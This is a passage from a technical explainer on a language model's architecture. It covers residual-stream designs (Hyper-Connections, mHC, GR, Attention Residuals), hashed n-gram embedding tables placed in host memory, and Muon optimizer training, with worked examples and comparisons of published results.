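Alternating Updates splits a wide vector into K blocks of normal width. Each layer 𝓛 then takes three steps:

1. Predict every block's new value from the old blocks: x̂_i = Σ_j p_ij x_j
2. Run the layer on one block k, with the blocks taking turns from layer to layer: x̃_k = 𝓛(x_k)
3. Correct every block by a multiple of the prediction error: x_i′ = x̂_i + g_i (x̃_k − x̂_k)

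The p's and g's are learned numbers. There are K² + K of them per layer, or 20 for four blocks.

Qwen's team tried a simpler version in which each sublayer read a weighted sum of four branches and wrote its output to just one of them, in rotation. This added only four learned numbers per sublayer but lowered the loss of a 25B model by about 0.01 after 400 billion tokens, so some of the benefit comes from width alone.

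Hyper-Connections has three operators, which read, write and mix. For branches R_i and a sublayer F (including its normalization), the formulas are:

x = Σ_i a_i R_i

R_i′ = Σ_j M_ij R_j + b_i F(x)

The numbers a_i control reading, the numbers b_i control writing, and the matrix M exchanges information between branches. In the static version, these values stay fixed after training, while the dynamic version computes them for each token from the contents of the stream.

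Zhu and colleagues tested dynamic Hyper-Connections on a 1B model trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Branches | Validation loss | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual | 2.811 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 2.819 | 62.3 |
| 2 | 2.802 | 63.0 |
| 4 | 2.781 | 63.8 |
| 8 | 2.778 | 62.8 |

Going from four branches to eight hardly lowered the loss further, and the benchmark average fell. Later designs, including mHC and GR, also use four.

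Mixing can make large training runs unstable, because a signal passes through one mixing matrix after another. If each matrix amplified it by 10%, 96 in a row would amplify it about 9,400 times. *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) reports amplification of up to about 3,000 times in a 27B model at DeepSeek, along with a sudden rise in loss during training.

Their remedy, manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC), allows only mixing matrices that have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each sum to one. With two branches, for example, the rows could be (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). If a channel holds 10 in one branch and 2 in the other, mixing changes these values to 7.6 and 4.4, but their average stays at 6. Multiplying such matrices together gives another matrix of the same kind, so the amplification can't build up.

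The software approximates this constraint by alternately rescaling the rows and columns, 20 times. The remaining error let amplification reach about 1.6. The 27B model's final loss was 0.021 lower than with an ordinary residual. DeepSeek reports that mHC adds 6.7% to training time.

### How GR reads and writes

GR takes five steps in every sublayer, according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*:

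1. Normalize each branch separately: R̂_i = RMSNorm(R_i; γ_i), where γ_i is a learned scale for each channel.
2. Join the four results into one vector r of 10,240 values and compute a read gate for every channel of every branch: (G_1, …, G_4) = σ(W_u SiLU(¼ W_d r)).
3. Average the gated branches to get the sublayer's input: x = ¼ Σ_i G_i ⊙ R̂_i.
4. Compute one write gate per branch: s = 2σ(¼ W_w r).
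5. Run the sublayer, y = F(x), and add its output to every branch: R_i′ = R_i + s_i y.

W_d compresses the 10,240 values to 320, and W_u expands them again. The read gates lie between 0 and 1 and the write gates between 0 and 2. A write gate of 1 gives ordinary residual addition.

Suppose there are two branches with two channels each, (7, 1) and (−7, 1), and ignore the learned scales. Normalization turns them into (1.4, 0.2) and (−1.4, 0.2). If the read gates are close to (1, 1) and (0, 1), the input is

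x = ½ [(1.4, 0.2) + (0, 0.2)] = (0.7, 0.2)

The sublayer receives the first channel from only one branch and the second channel from both. A single read gate per branch couldn't produce this result. The second branch's gate would have to be zero to get 0.7 in the first channel, and that would leave only 0.1 in the second channel. If the sublayer then outputs (2, 0) and the write gates are 1.5 and 0.5, the branches become (10, 1) and (−6, 1).

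GR keeps the dynamic reading of Hyper-Connections but gives each channel its own gate. Writing uses only one number per branch because Qwen's team gained almost nothing from finer control there. The team dropped mixing after finding that it brought no significant improvement once reading and writing were flexible enough.

The read gate comes from earlier Qwen research on a few channels that hold very large values for nearly every token. RMSNorm divides by the vector's overall size, so one very large value shrinks all the others. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these outliers mainly serve to rescale the rest of the vector, which an explicit gate can do directly. In the paper's test on a 2B model, adding such a gate after each normalization reduced the largest value from about 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951.

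### Level with mHC on quality

The team compared four residual designs in models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, each trained on 560 billion tokens. The average score covers the same nine benchmarks used to compare token mixers.

| Residual design | Loss | MMLU-Pro | MATH | EvalPlus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (pre-norm) | 1.617 | 38.40 | 53.92 | 49.25 | 50.91 |
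| Static mHC | 1.596 | 43.69 | 55.08 | 49.59 | 52.49 |
| Dynamic mHC | 1.594 | 45.84 | 59.54 | 52.16 | 54.47 |
| GR | 1.590 | 46.02 | 61.18 | 51.36 | 54.66 |

GR's lead of 3.75 points over the ordinary residual is too large to be noise. Some of it could come from GR's additional parameters, since the team doesn't say whether it made other parts smaller to compensate.

GR's lead over dynamic mHC is 0.19 points, less than the run-to-run noise in the Laguna model's average score, and GR scored lower on four of the nine benchmarks. Qwen's team also calls the two designs comparable and argues for GR on the grounds of efficiency and stability.

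### Why DeepSeek valued mixing and Qwen didn't

DeepSeek's experiment seems to contradict Qwen's decision to drop mixing. When Xie and colleagues turned on the three operators of Hyper-Connections one at a time, learned mixing lowered the loss by 0.022, learned reading by another 0.003 and learned writing by another 0.002.

The order in which the operators were added probably explains the difference. Before DeepSeek turned on mixing, every sublayer read the plain average of the branches and wrote the same output to each. Branches that start as identical copies then stay identical, so the extra width is useless. Mixing was the first operator that could make them differ, so its measured gain included the benefit of widening the stream. Qwen's team tested mixing last, when dynamic reading and writing already kept the branches distinct. DeepSeek's table has no row with learned reading and writing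 but no mixing, the combination GR uses.

Other researchers have since studied that combination. *GHC* (2026) calls it "Identity Hyper-Connections" because the mixing matrix becomes the identity matrix, which leaves every branch unchanged.

### Is GR cheaper?

Carrying four branches adds memory traffic. Xie and colleagues calculate that, for each token in one sublayer, an ordinary residual reads or writes three vectors of normal width, while Hyper-Connections with four branches reads or writes about 34. These counts exclude the sublayer's own work. Mixing accounts for eight of the 34, four read and four written. According to Qwen's team, dropping mixing saves one full read of the stream in every sublayer.

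The saving may be smaller against a well-optimized mHC. DeepSeek's software mixes the branches and writes the new output in a single pass, which reads five vectors and stores four. GR's write step moves the same amount of data, since it also reads the four old branches and the sublayer's output and stores four new branches.

GR's detailed read gate uses 6.6 million parameters in each sublayer, as many as a full 2,560 × 2,560 matrix. At the same width, mHC would need only about 0.25 million to compute all three of its operators.

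Generating one token for a single user requires reading about 1.3 GB of gate weights across all 96 sublayers, at two bytes per parameter. The stream adds only about 6 MB of traffic, even if the software reads it twice and writes it once in every sublayer. Stream traffic matters more in prefill and training, when thousands of tokens share each read of the weights.

*FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with this model, measured the training cost on one Nvidia B200 GPU. The times are for one GR read and write at a length of 131K, including the backward pass:

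| Implementation | Time | Memory kept for the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch | 75.2 ms | 15.8 GiB |
| Compiled PyTorch | 34.7 ms | 5.8 GiB |
| Custom fused code | 17.8 ms | 0.7 GiB |

With 96 such pairs in the model, GR takes about 3.3 seconds per pass in the compiled version and 1.7 seconds in the custom one. The custom code merges several operations and, when needed, recomputes intermediate results that take little compute. It cut the training time of a complete GDN layer by 31%, so GR can be a large part of a layer's training time when the code isn't optimized for it.

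These figures don't include mHC, and Qwen has published no direct speed comparison of GR and mHC. The stability argument is stronger. GR has no mixing matrices that could amplify signals, so it needs no constraint to prevent this, and in Qwen's stress tests the gate sharply reduced loss spikes.

### A close contest with Attention Residuals

Moonshot AI took a different approach to the crowded stream. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, let each sublayer choose among the outputs of all earlier ones. The method, AttnRes, works like attention across the model's depth instead of across the text:

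x_l = Σ_i α_il v_i, where α_il = softmax_i(q_l · RMSNorm(v_i))

Here v_0 is the token's embedding, the other v_i are the outputs of earlier sublayers, and q_l is a learned query for sublayer l. The query is the same for all tokens, but the outputs differ, so the weights can still vary from token to token.

Full AttnRes must keep every earlier output while it processes a token, which *Depth Memory* (2026) identifies as a memory overhead at inference. In a 28-layer model, the last sublayer selects from 56 vectors, whereas GR always carries four. Block AttnRes reduces the number by summing groups of neighbouring outputs and selecting from the sums. Chen and colleagues tested the block version in a 48B model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it improved results on every task they evaluated. Raschka, in *Attention Residuals*, puts its overhead at about 4% in training and 2% at inference.

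Qwen's team compared these designs with GR in 28-layer models, with and without the gate from its earlier research. The figures are final training losses:

| Residual design | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (pre-norm) | 1.789 | 1.787 |
| Block AttnRes, groups of 4 | 1.773 | 1.768 |
| Block AttnRes, groups of 2 | 1.770 | 1.766 |
| Full AttnRes | 1.762 | 1.758 |
| GR | | 1.762 |

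Full AttnRes is ahead of GR by 0.004 when both have gates. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes the two as level, but that compares AttnRes without a gate to GR, which has one built in. The 0.004 gap is small but probably real, since the team treats differences below 0.001 as close to noise in another experiment.

GR did better than Block AttnRes, the version of AttnRes meant for large models. In a 48-layer test, GR reached a loss of 1.707, against 1.711 for the block version with groups of four, apparently without the gate. The team reports no benchmark scores for these comparisons, although its own mHC results show that a tiny difference in loss can come with a large difference in benchmark scores.

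### What the four branches carry

Leaving out mixing makes GR easier to analyse, because each branch is simply its starting value plus a weighted sum of earlier outputs:

R_c = R_c⁽⁰⁾ + Σ_u s_c⁽ᵘ⁾ y⁽ᵘ⁾

Qwen's team could therefore trace how much each sublayer contributes to the input of every later one. For each branch, they divide the output that a sublayer wrote by the branch's current size, then apply the learned scale and the read gate. They add the results across branches to get the sublayer's contribution. Its share is the length of that contribution divided by the total length of all contributions.

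The team did this for a 20-layer model with GR and for an otherwise identical model with one stream. With the first layer numbered 0, some of the results were:

| Output from | Read by | Share with one stream | Share with GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, GDN | Layer 15, attention | 0.020 | 0.138 |
| Layer 0, feed-forward | Layer 15 | 0.008 | 0.058 |
| Layer 0, feed-forward | Layer 2 | 0.139 | 0.192 |

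Thirty sublayers come before the attention in layer 15, so an equal split would give each about 0.033. The first GDN output gets four times as much. Its share stays between 0.072 and 0.138 for the readers from layer 10 to layer 19, with no downward trend.

One branch carries these long-range connections, and the other three mostly connect nearby layers. The first layer writes strongly to the long-range branch, and later layers barely change it. In the earlier example, the first of 30 equal outputs had a relative size of 18%. That would rise to 88% if the 29 later outputs entered a branch at a tenth of their strength. The layers that read most strongly from the long-range branch are attention layers, which may be using early information that the GDN layers have since compressed away.

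The same division of labour appeared in all five GR models the team examined. The typical connection spanned 10.9 layers on the long-range branch and 3.4 to 3.9 on the others. Which branch became the long-range one was arbitrary, because the four are interchangeable at the start of training.

GR strengthened short connections as well as long ones. Summed over all readers, connections between adjacent layers gained 0.96 in share and those longer than 12 layers gained 0.91, while those of 2 to 12 layers lost 3.21. Because each reader's shares add up to one, the remaining 1.34 must have gone to connections within a single layer, from its token mixer to its feed-forward network. The average connection length hardly changed.

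This analysis shows where a sublayer's input comes from, but not whether the large contributions are useful. The team reports no test that removed the long-range branch or blocked its connections, so the link between these paths and GR's better scores is plausible but unproven.

### The two-branch shortcut

Two of the four branches usually received most of what a sublayer wrote, so Qwen's team tried to reduce memory traffic by restricting each sublayer to the two branches with the highest gate values, either from the start of training or from partway through. This made the model worse, but the damage appeared only after post-training. Varying the number of branches from layer to layer didn't prevent it.

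*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* is inconsistent about whether the shortcut restricted reads or writes. It introduces the experiment as an attempt to "sparsify the read", then describes "sparse writes" in which each block reads only two branches, and its conclusion again attributes the problem to sparse writes. The procedure described fits reading better, but GR computes its gates from all four branches, and the paper doesn't explain how the software could pick two without first reading the others.

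The team gives no scores for the failed version and doesn't explain why it failed. Perhaps the discarded branches sometimes held early information that mattered little in pretraining but more in long answers. *xHC* (2026) explores using more branches, which makes sparse updates easier, but Qwen's team decided against this because more branches need more memory.

### Storing the stream in eight bits

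The team had more success storing the stream in FP8, which takes one byte per value instead of the two taken by the usual format, BF16. This shrinks the four branches from 20 KiB to 10 KiB per token and halves the traffic for moving them.

FP8 is much less precise. In a common variant, the representable numbers between 16 and 32 are 2 apart, so adding 0.5 to a stored value of 20 has no effect. This could be a problem for a stream that accumulates 96 outputs, especially if a few values grow very large. The gates in GR, attention and GDN help keep the values in a narrow range by limiting what each sublayer adds.

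Qwen's team reports almost no loss in quality from FP8 storage but gives no scores. It also doesn't say whether it repeated the check after post-training, the stage that exposed the fault in the two-branch shortcut.

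## What do the 51 billion n-gram embedding parameters add?

The n-gram table acts as a memory for short phrases, and adding it clearly improved Qwen's test models. Extra experts of the same total size did about as well on benchmarks, so the table's main advantage is that its parameters take few resources to use.

### From a phrase to sixteen rows

An ordinary embedding table has one row for each token in the vocabulary. With this vocabulary, a table would need about 62 billion rows to cover every pair of tokens and about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ to cover every sequence of three. The model instead uses hashing, a fixed calculation that turns any sequence into a row number in a much smaller table.

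*Lookup-Table Recurrent Language Models for Long Tail Speech Recognition* (2021) gives a simple version. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a table of U rows, the row number for tokens t₀, t₁ and t₂ is

(t₀ + t₁V + t₂V²) mod U

where "mod U" means the remainder after dividing by U. Suppose a tiny vocabulary has 100 tokens, and the phrase "the Suez Canal" consists of tokens 3, 41 and 59. When the model reaches "Canal", it looks up both the last two tokens and the last three. In this example, each length has two tables, one with 7 rows and one with 11:

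| Phrase | Number before division | Row in the 7-row table | Row in the 11-row table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal | 41 + 59 × 100 = 5,941 | 5 | 1 |
| green tea (tokens 20 and 31) | 20 + 31 × 100 = 3,120 | 5 | 7 |
| the Suez Canal | 3 + 41 × 100 + 59 × 10,000 = 594,103 | 6 | 4 |

"Suez Canal" and "green tea" share a row in the first table, which is called a collision. If training pulls a value in that row towards 1 for one phrase and equally often towards −1 for the other, the value ends up near 0 and helps neither. In the second table, the phrases have separate rows, so training can move the value to 1 for one and −1 for the other. The model joins the rows from both tables, so the two phrases still get different embeddings.

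Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses eight hash functions for pairs of tokens and eight for sequences of three, each of which selects a row of 160 values. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-NVFP4*, lesj0610 reports that the full table has 320,001,536 rows, which is about 20 million for each hash function. If the hashes are well mixed, two particular pairs have a 1 in 20 million chance of colliding under one function and practically no chance under all eight.

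Most rows still hold information about several phrases. What the model learns about one phrase adds up across its eight rows, but the interference comes from different phrases in each row, so it partly cancels. If the interference in each row is independent and equally strong, using eight rows improves the ratio of signal to interference by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

### Adjusting the rows to the context

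The rows are the same wherever a phrase occurs, so the model has to decide how much to use them. LMSYS give most of the remaining steps, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, add the details of the gate and the convolution:

1. From the joined vector e, compute a value v = W_V e and a separate key for each of the four residual branches, k_m = W_m e.
2. Measure how well each key matches its branch R_m: z_m = RMSNorm(R_m) · RMSNorm(k_m) / √2560.
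3. Turn the match into a gate between 0 and 1: g_m = σ(sign(z_m) √|z_m|).
4. Scale the value for each branch: u_m = g_m v.
5. Add the result to the branch, along with a short convolution c_m: R_m′ = R_m + u_m + c_m.

A match score of 4 gives a gate of 0.88, and a score of −4 gives 0.12. Without the square root, the second gate would be only 0.02, which would shut out the memory almost completely. The convolution combines the scaled values from the current position with those from 3, 6 and 9 tokens earlier.

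Chen and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has a similar memory, phrases that are frequent in ordinary text tended to have smaller gates. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", for example, the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". LMSYS describe Qwen's table in the opposite way, as mattering most for common phrases.

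Their compression tests suggest that the same is true of Qwen's model. The tests stored some rows more precisely than others. Choosing the rows with the largest gates for this preserved the most little-known facts, while choosing the most frequently used rows preserved fewer than choosing at random.

### Why ordinary memory is fast enough

Because the row numbers depend only on the text, the software can request all 16 rows from host memory (the computer's ordinary memory) as soon as it has picked a token. The rows arrive while the GPU works on layer 1. For a prompt, the software can work out every row number at the start.

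A router, by contrast, needs the token's current vector, so the router in layer 20 can't choose experts until the first 19 layers and layer 20's own token mixer have finished. If the experts were in host memory, the GPU would have to wait for the chosen experts to load in every layer.

The rows also contain far less data than the experts. One token's 16 rows take up 5 KiB at two bytes per value, while the ten experts in one layer take up 98 MB. Over a 64 GB/s link, about the peak speed of a modern connection between a computer and its GPU, transferring the experts would take 1.5 milliseconds per layer, or 74 milliseconds per token for all 48 layers. The rows would take less than a microsecond, plus a short delay to start the request.

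In LMSYS's tests on four Nvidia H200 GPUs, moving the n-gram embedding table to host memory changed throughput by an average of only 0.07% with one, two or four requests at a time. LMSYS reports no results for a busier server, where more tokens would need rows from the table at once. The vLLM software also keeps the table in host memory by default.

A cache could help under heavier load, since a few phrases make up much of any text. Chen and colleagues found that half of all lookups in one of DeepSeek's tables for pairs went to 0.33% of the rows.

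### Where the idea came from

Google used a simpler form of embedding memory in Gemma 3n, a 2025 model designed for phones and laptops. Its per-layer embeddings (PLE) give each layer an extra vector for the current token, and they can also be stored outside the accelerator's memory. Qwen's model files use the abbreviation PLE too, although Qwen has only one such layer and looks up its embeddings using several tokens.

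Qwen's layer is closer to Engram, which DeepSeek and Peking University presented in January 2026 in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., 2026). Engram combines several hash functions with a gate that depends on the context. Cheng, Tian and colleagues argue that ordinary language models waste their early layers on piecing together familiar names. In one example, a model needed about six layers to represent "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person. A lookup can supply some of that information at once, which leaves later layers free for other work. By one measure of similarity, layer 5 of their model with Engram most resembled layer 12 of the model without it.

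Engram first merges variants of the same word, such as "Apple" and "apple", which reduces the number of distinct tokens by 23%. Qwen's team tried merging variants, giving pairs and triples different amounts of space, and treating frequent phrases separately, but saw no consistent gain from any of these. The released model hashes the original, unmerged token IDs.

Another paper from the same month, *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), introduces LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model from the Chinese company Meituan with 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in n-gram embeddings. For comparison, Meituan trained a model of the same size that used those parameters for additional experts.

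### Where to put the table

Qwen's team tested different positions for the n-gram embedding table while keeping its size fixed. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports these results, among others. The average covers the same nine benchmarks as the comparisons of token mixers and residual designs.

| Position | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 45.44 |
| Layer 1 | 1.541 | 47.30 |
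| Layer 2 | 1.541 | 47.94 |
| Layer 3 | 1.543 | 46.76 |
| Layer 10 | 1.544 | 46.62 |
| Layer 15 | 1.543 | 47.37 |
| Layer 25 | 1.541 | 47.40 |
| Layers 2 and 15 | 1.541 | 47.01 |
| Layers 2 and 25 | 1.540 | 47.75 |

Adding the table at any tested position raised the score by at least 1.1 points, but the scores followed no clear pattern with depth. Layer 2 had the highest average, though some of its lead may be luck. Splitting the table between two layers gave no consistent benefit. The team chose layer 2 because the table's rows can be fetched while layer 1 runs.

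Cheng and colleagues also found layer 2 to be the best single position, but in their 12-layer model the results got worse at greater depth. They describe a trade-off in which an early lookup saves the network more work, while a later one can use a gate with more context to draw on. In Qwen's test, layer 25 reached the same loss as layer 2, so the benefit of an early lookup seems less general than their result suggested. Cheng and colleagues also gained little from splitting the memory between two layers, which lowered the loss from 1.770 to 1.768.

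### Tables or experts at the same total size?

The team's second experiment kept the total parameter count fixed and removed experts to make room for the n-gram embedding table. Its nine benchmarks include two Chinese knowledge tests, C-Eval and CMMLU, but no coding tests. The averages are unweighted means of the published scores.

| Share of parameters in the table | Loss | Average score | MMLU | MATH | C-Eval |
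|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (experts only) | 1.202 | 58.5 | 68.25 | 46.02 | 70.78 |
| 10% | 1.200 | 58.1 | 68.15 | 45.64 | 70.93 |
| 25% | 1.197 | 58.2 | 67.71 | 46.56 | 70.71 |
| 50% | 1.201 | 58.0 | 67.75 | 44.62 | 72.49 |

Loss was lowest with 25% of the parameters in the n-gram table, but the model with only experts had the highest average score. The differences between the averages are small enough to be noise. On text from outside the training data, perplexity was also nearly the same with 0%, 10% and 25% of the parameters in the table, and slightly worse with 50%.

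Cheng and colleagues had reported much clearer gains. Their models' loss was also lowest with about 20–25% of the spare parameters (those not active for a given token) in the memory, and in a 10B model it fell by 0.014, nearly three times as much as in Qwen's test. They also compared two 27B models trained on the same 262 billion tokens, one with 72 routed experts per layer and the other with 55 and a 5.7B-parameter memory. The model with the memory scored higher on all 27 benchmarks, which is unlikely to be chance, and gained 3.0 points on MMLU and 5.0 on BBH.

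Training length could explain part of the difference. The 27B models were trained on about 69 tokens per active parameter, while Qwen's experiments used 300. With more training, the experts may learn many of the same phrases themselves, which would make a separate memory less useful. But Cheng and colleagues also trained a third model with a larger memory, and its lead in training loss was still growing when training ended.

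The token mixers are another possible cause. Cheng and colleagues used attention in every layer, whereas Qwen's usual hybrid includes GDN layers, which contain a short convolution that already combines neighbouring tokens. If Qwen used that hybrid in this experiment, the n-gram embeddings may have had less to add on short phrases. The technical report doesn't specify which mixer Qwen used here or how large the model was.

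Qwen's experiment may also have been too small to detect a benefit. In the placement test, adding the table at layer 2 lowered the loss by 0.044 and raised the average score by 2.5 points. At the same rate, the 0.005 drop in loss in the fixed-size test would raise the score by about 0.3 points, too little to detect reliably with one run per setting. Qwen's result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit in its setup, but a small one remains possible.

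### Making the table larger

The team concluded that experts and n-gram tables serve different functions. In the third experiment, the team kept all the experts and added n-gram tables of increasing size. Their sizes are given as multiples of the ordinary vocabulary, which has about 250,000 tokens. The third column is the mean of the seven benchmarks that aren't specifically Chinese.

| Table size | Loss | Seven other benchmarks | C-Eval | CMMLU |
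|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 45.2 | 66.91 | 68.10 |
| 20× | 1.553 | 48.0 | 71.75 | 72.29 |
| 50× | 1.541 | 48.2 | 72.12 | 72.48 |
| 100× | 1.534 | 47.9 | 73.75 | 72.73 |
| 200× | 1.526 | 47.4 | 74.94 | 73.24 |

Each doubling of the table lowered loss by 0.007 to 0.009. Cheng and colleagues saw a similarly steady decline as they enlarged their memory. But most of Qwen's benchmark gains came with the smallest table, and some scores fell with larger ones. The MATH score, for example, rose from 32.52 to 37.38 at 20×, then dropped to 35.34 at 200×.

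The two Chinese tests improved at every step, and the team doesn't explain why. Both tests mostly measure knowledge, but so does MMLU, which hardly changed after 50×. Chinese names and set phrases may often fit into two or three tokens, which would suit n-gram embeddings, but Qwen hasn't published a test of this idea.

The same number of parameters would be about as useful in experts, but an n-gram embedding table can stay in host memory, and the model reads only 16 rows per token however large the table is. This helps explain why Qwen would add one.

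### What size did Qwen ship?

The model card lists an n-gram embedding size of 20,000,000, which matches the number of rows for each hash function and is about 80 times the ordinary vocabulary. If the experiments counted table size the same way, the released model falls between the 50× and 100× versions. At that size, scores on the Chinese benchmarks were still improving, but scores on the others had levelled off.

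The table holds 29% of the parameters in the backbone and table combined. This is close to the 25% share that had the lowest loss in the fixed-size experiment, but Qwen gives no reason for the final size.

### What the finished model loses without it

Two outside groups tested the released model with every lookup returning zeros. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, did the same with two other models that have n-gram tables:

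| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | LongCat-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (little-known facts) | 36.3 → 26.6 | 44.2 → 20.9 | 26.6 → 11.8 |
| MMLU | 86.8 → 85.9 | 88.2 → 82.2 | 80.8 → 28.5 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 → 83.0 | 96.4 → 95.8 | 90.8 → 13.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 95.7 → 94.5 | 97.6 → 90.2 | 68.9 → 9.1 |

Qwen's model mostly lost specific facts. Its TriviaQA score fell from 82.3 to 73.4. Chen and colleagues found similar losses of 12.9 points on PopQA and 9.7 on TriviaQA. Qwen's model kept nearly all of its MMLU score, perhaps because MMLU's questions cover better-known material and are multiple-choice.

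When Chen and colleagues compressed Qwen's table to about one bit per value instead of removing it, accuracy fell by 0.7 points on the quarter of PopQA questions about the most popular subjects and by 2.6 to 3.7 points on each of the other three quarters. This again suggests that the table matters most for less familiar facts.

DeepSeek's model depends more on its tables, which have nearly four times as many parameters as Qwen's. LongCat-Flash-Lite has almost half its parameters in n-gram embeddings and barely works without them.

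These tests show what the finished model keeps in its table, but they overstate what the table adds. During training, the rest of the network did not need to learn facts that the table already supplied. A model trained without the table would probably store some of them in its experts. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison at equal total size, the model with the memory scored only 0.2 points higher on PopQA than the one with more experts. None of Qwen's own benchmarks for the table directly tests such little-known facts, so how much the table helps with them in Qwen's design is unknown.

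## How was the model trained, and what kept training stable?

Qwen's team trained most of the model's matrices with the Muon optimizer, using larger batches and a higher learning rate than its Qwen3.5 recipe prescribed. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the full-scale run had no loss spikes. Tests on smaller models suggest that Muon and the gate inside GR both helped prevent them.

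### How Muon differs from AdamW

Training calculates a gradient for every parameter, which shows how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The optimizer turns the gradients into updates. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, treats each parameter separately. It keeps running averages of the gradient g and its square:

m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g

v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²

It then subtracts η m / (√v + ε) from the parameter, where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients.

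Muon treats each matrix as a whole. It keeps only one running average, the momentum M, and splits it into separate directions using the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ. The diagonal of Σ holds the strengths of these directions, called singular values. Muon sets them all to 1, which is known as orthogonalization, and updates the weights W by

W ← W − η γ UVᵀ

where γ is a scaling factor. Both optimizers also apply weight decay.

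For example, suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has a constant gradient with rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5). The gradient's singular values are 10, for the direction in which both channels change together, and 1, for the direction in which they change by opposite amounts. AdamW divides each entry by its own size, so its step has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), with no component in the weaker direction. Muon's step has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), with equal strength in both directions.

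The factor γ makes the step size independent of the matrix's shape. The entries of an orthogonalized A × B matrix have a root mean square of 1/√max(A, B), so larger matrices would otherwise change more slowly. Qwen uses γ = 0.2 √max(A, B), which makes the root mean square 0.2 for every matrix. For an expert's 640 × 2,560 matrix, γ is about 10. The rule comes from Moonshot AI. *AdaMuon* (2025) explains that it matches the typical size of AdamW's updates, so both optimizers can share one learning-rate schedule.

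*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) names this scaling and weight decay as the two keys to using Muon in large models, and estimates that Muon needs about half as much computation as AdamW. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) lists Kimi K2 and K3, DeepSeek-V4, and the GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 series among the large models trained with Muon.

Muon's benchmark gains are less uniform. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, an NVIDIA study by Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), compared the optimizers on a 30B mixture-of-experts model trained on 3 trillion tokens. At the same batch size, Muon raised the MMLU-Pro score from 54.5 to 58.2 but left the coding average unchanged. In a 72B model, Muon with a doubled batch raised the coding average by 4.5 points and lowered the mathematics average by 3.3. Qwen has published no benchmark comparison of Muon and AdamW for its own architecture.

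### Eight steps of orthogonalization

Computing the decomposition exactly would be slow on GPUs. Muon approximates the result with Newton–Schulz iteration, which uses only matrix multiplication. The software first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the simplest version, it then repeats

X ← (3/2) X − (1/2) X Xᵀ X

which changes each singular value x to 1.5x − 0.5x³. In the example, the singular values 10 and 1 start as 0.995 and 0.100. The first stays close to 1, and the second grows:

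| Steps | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller singular value | 0.100 | 0.221 | 0.473 | 0.656 | 0.843 | 0.965 | 0.998 |

Real matrices have much smaller singular values, which this version multiplies by only 1.5 at each step. A common alternative with fixed coefficients multiplies them by 3.4, but its error levels off at about 0.3. Qwen uses the method from *The Polar Express* (Amsel, Persson and colleagues, 2025), which changes the coefficients at every step to minimize the worst possible error. In the paper's test, a 774M-parameter model reached a loss of 3.340 with this method and 3.398 with the fixed coefficients.

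Qwen's team runs eight steps. For singular values of at least 0.03, Amsel and colleagues' formula gives a maximum error of 0.80 after five steps and 0.003 after eight, though the actual error is usually smaller. Qwen reports that the extra accuracy made gradient spikes smaller and rarer in its stress tests, but gives no figures.

Eight steps take roughly 32 × max(A, B) × min(A, B)² operations for each matrix, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for all the experts. With a batch of 25 million tokens, that is about 0.3% of the arithmetic in a training step. Small experts keep this share low because the work per parameter is proportional to a matrix's shorter side. *Dion3* (2026) gives small expert matrices as one reason Moonshot could use Muon at a trillion parameters.

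Orthogonalization makes the work harder to divide among GPUs because it needs the whole matrix, and training software usually cuts matrices into pieces. Orthogonalizing a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix also takes twice as long as a 2,560 × 640 one, although both have the same number of parameters. Qwen's software, Canzona, therefore assigns whole matrices to GPUs and balances the estimated arithmetic instead of the parameter count.

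### Which weights use Muon?

Muon suits matrices that transform one vector into another. Qwen uses AdamW or plain Adam for the rest:

| Weights | Optimizer | Qwen's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and GDN queries, keys, values and outputs | Muon | They act as linear maps |
| Routed and shared experts | Muon | They act as linear maps |
| Key and value matrices of the n-gram layer | Muon | They act as linear maps |
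| Router | AdamW | Muon unsettled it early in training |
| GR's two read-gate matrices | AdamW | Better results, perhaps because the matrices are so elongated |
| Output gates of attention and GDN | AdamW | Equal or slightly better results |
| GDN decay and write gates | AdamW | Each head's gate has only a vector of weights |
| Input embedding and output head | AdamW | No specific reason given |
| N-gram tables | Adam without weight decay | None given |

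The experts are so large that Muon still updates about 98% of the backbone's parameters. Muon keeps one running average for each of these parameters instead of two, which saves about 490 GB across the training hardware at four bytes per value.

Qwen turned off weight decay for the n-gram tables, perhaps because most rows store uncommon phrases. Weight decay would shrink a row at every update, even if none of its phrases had appeared.

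### Does AdamW keep the router stable?

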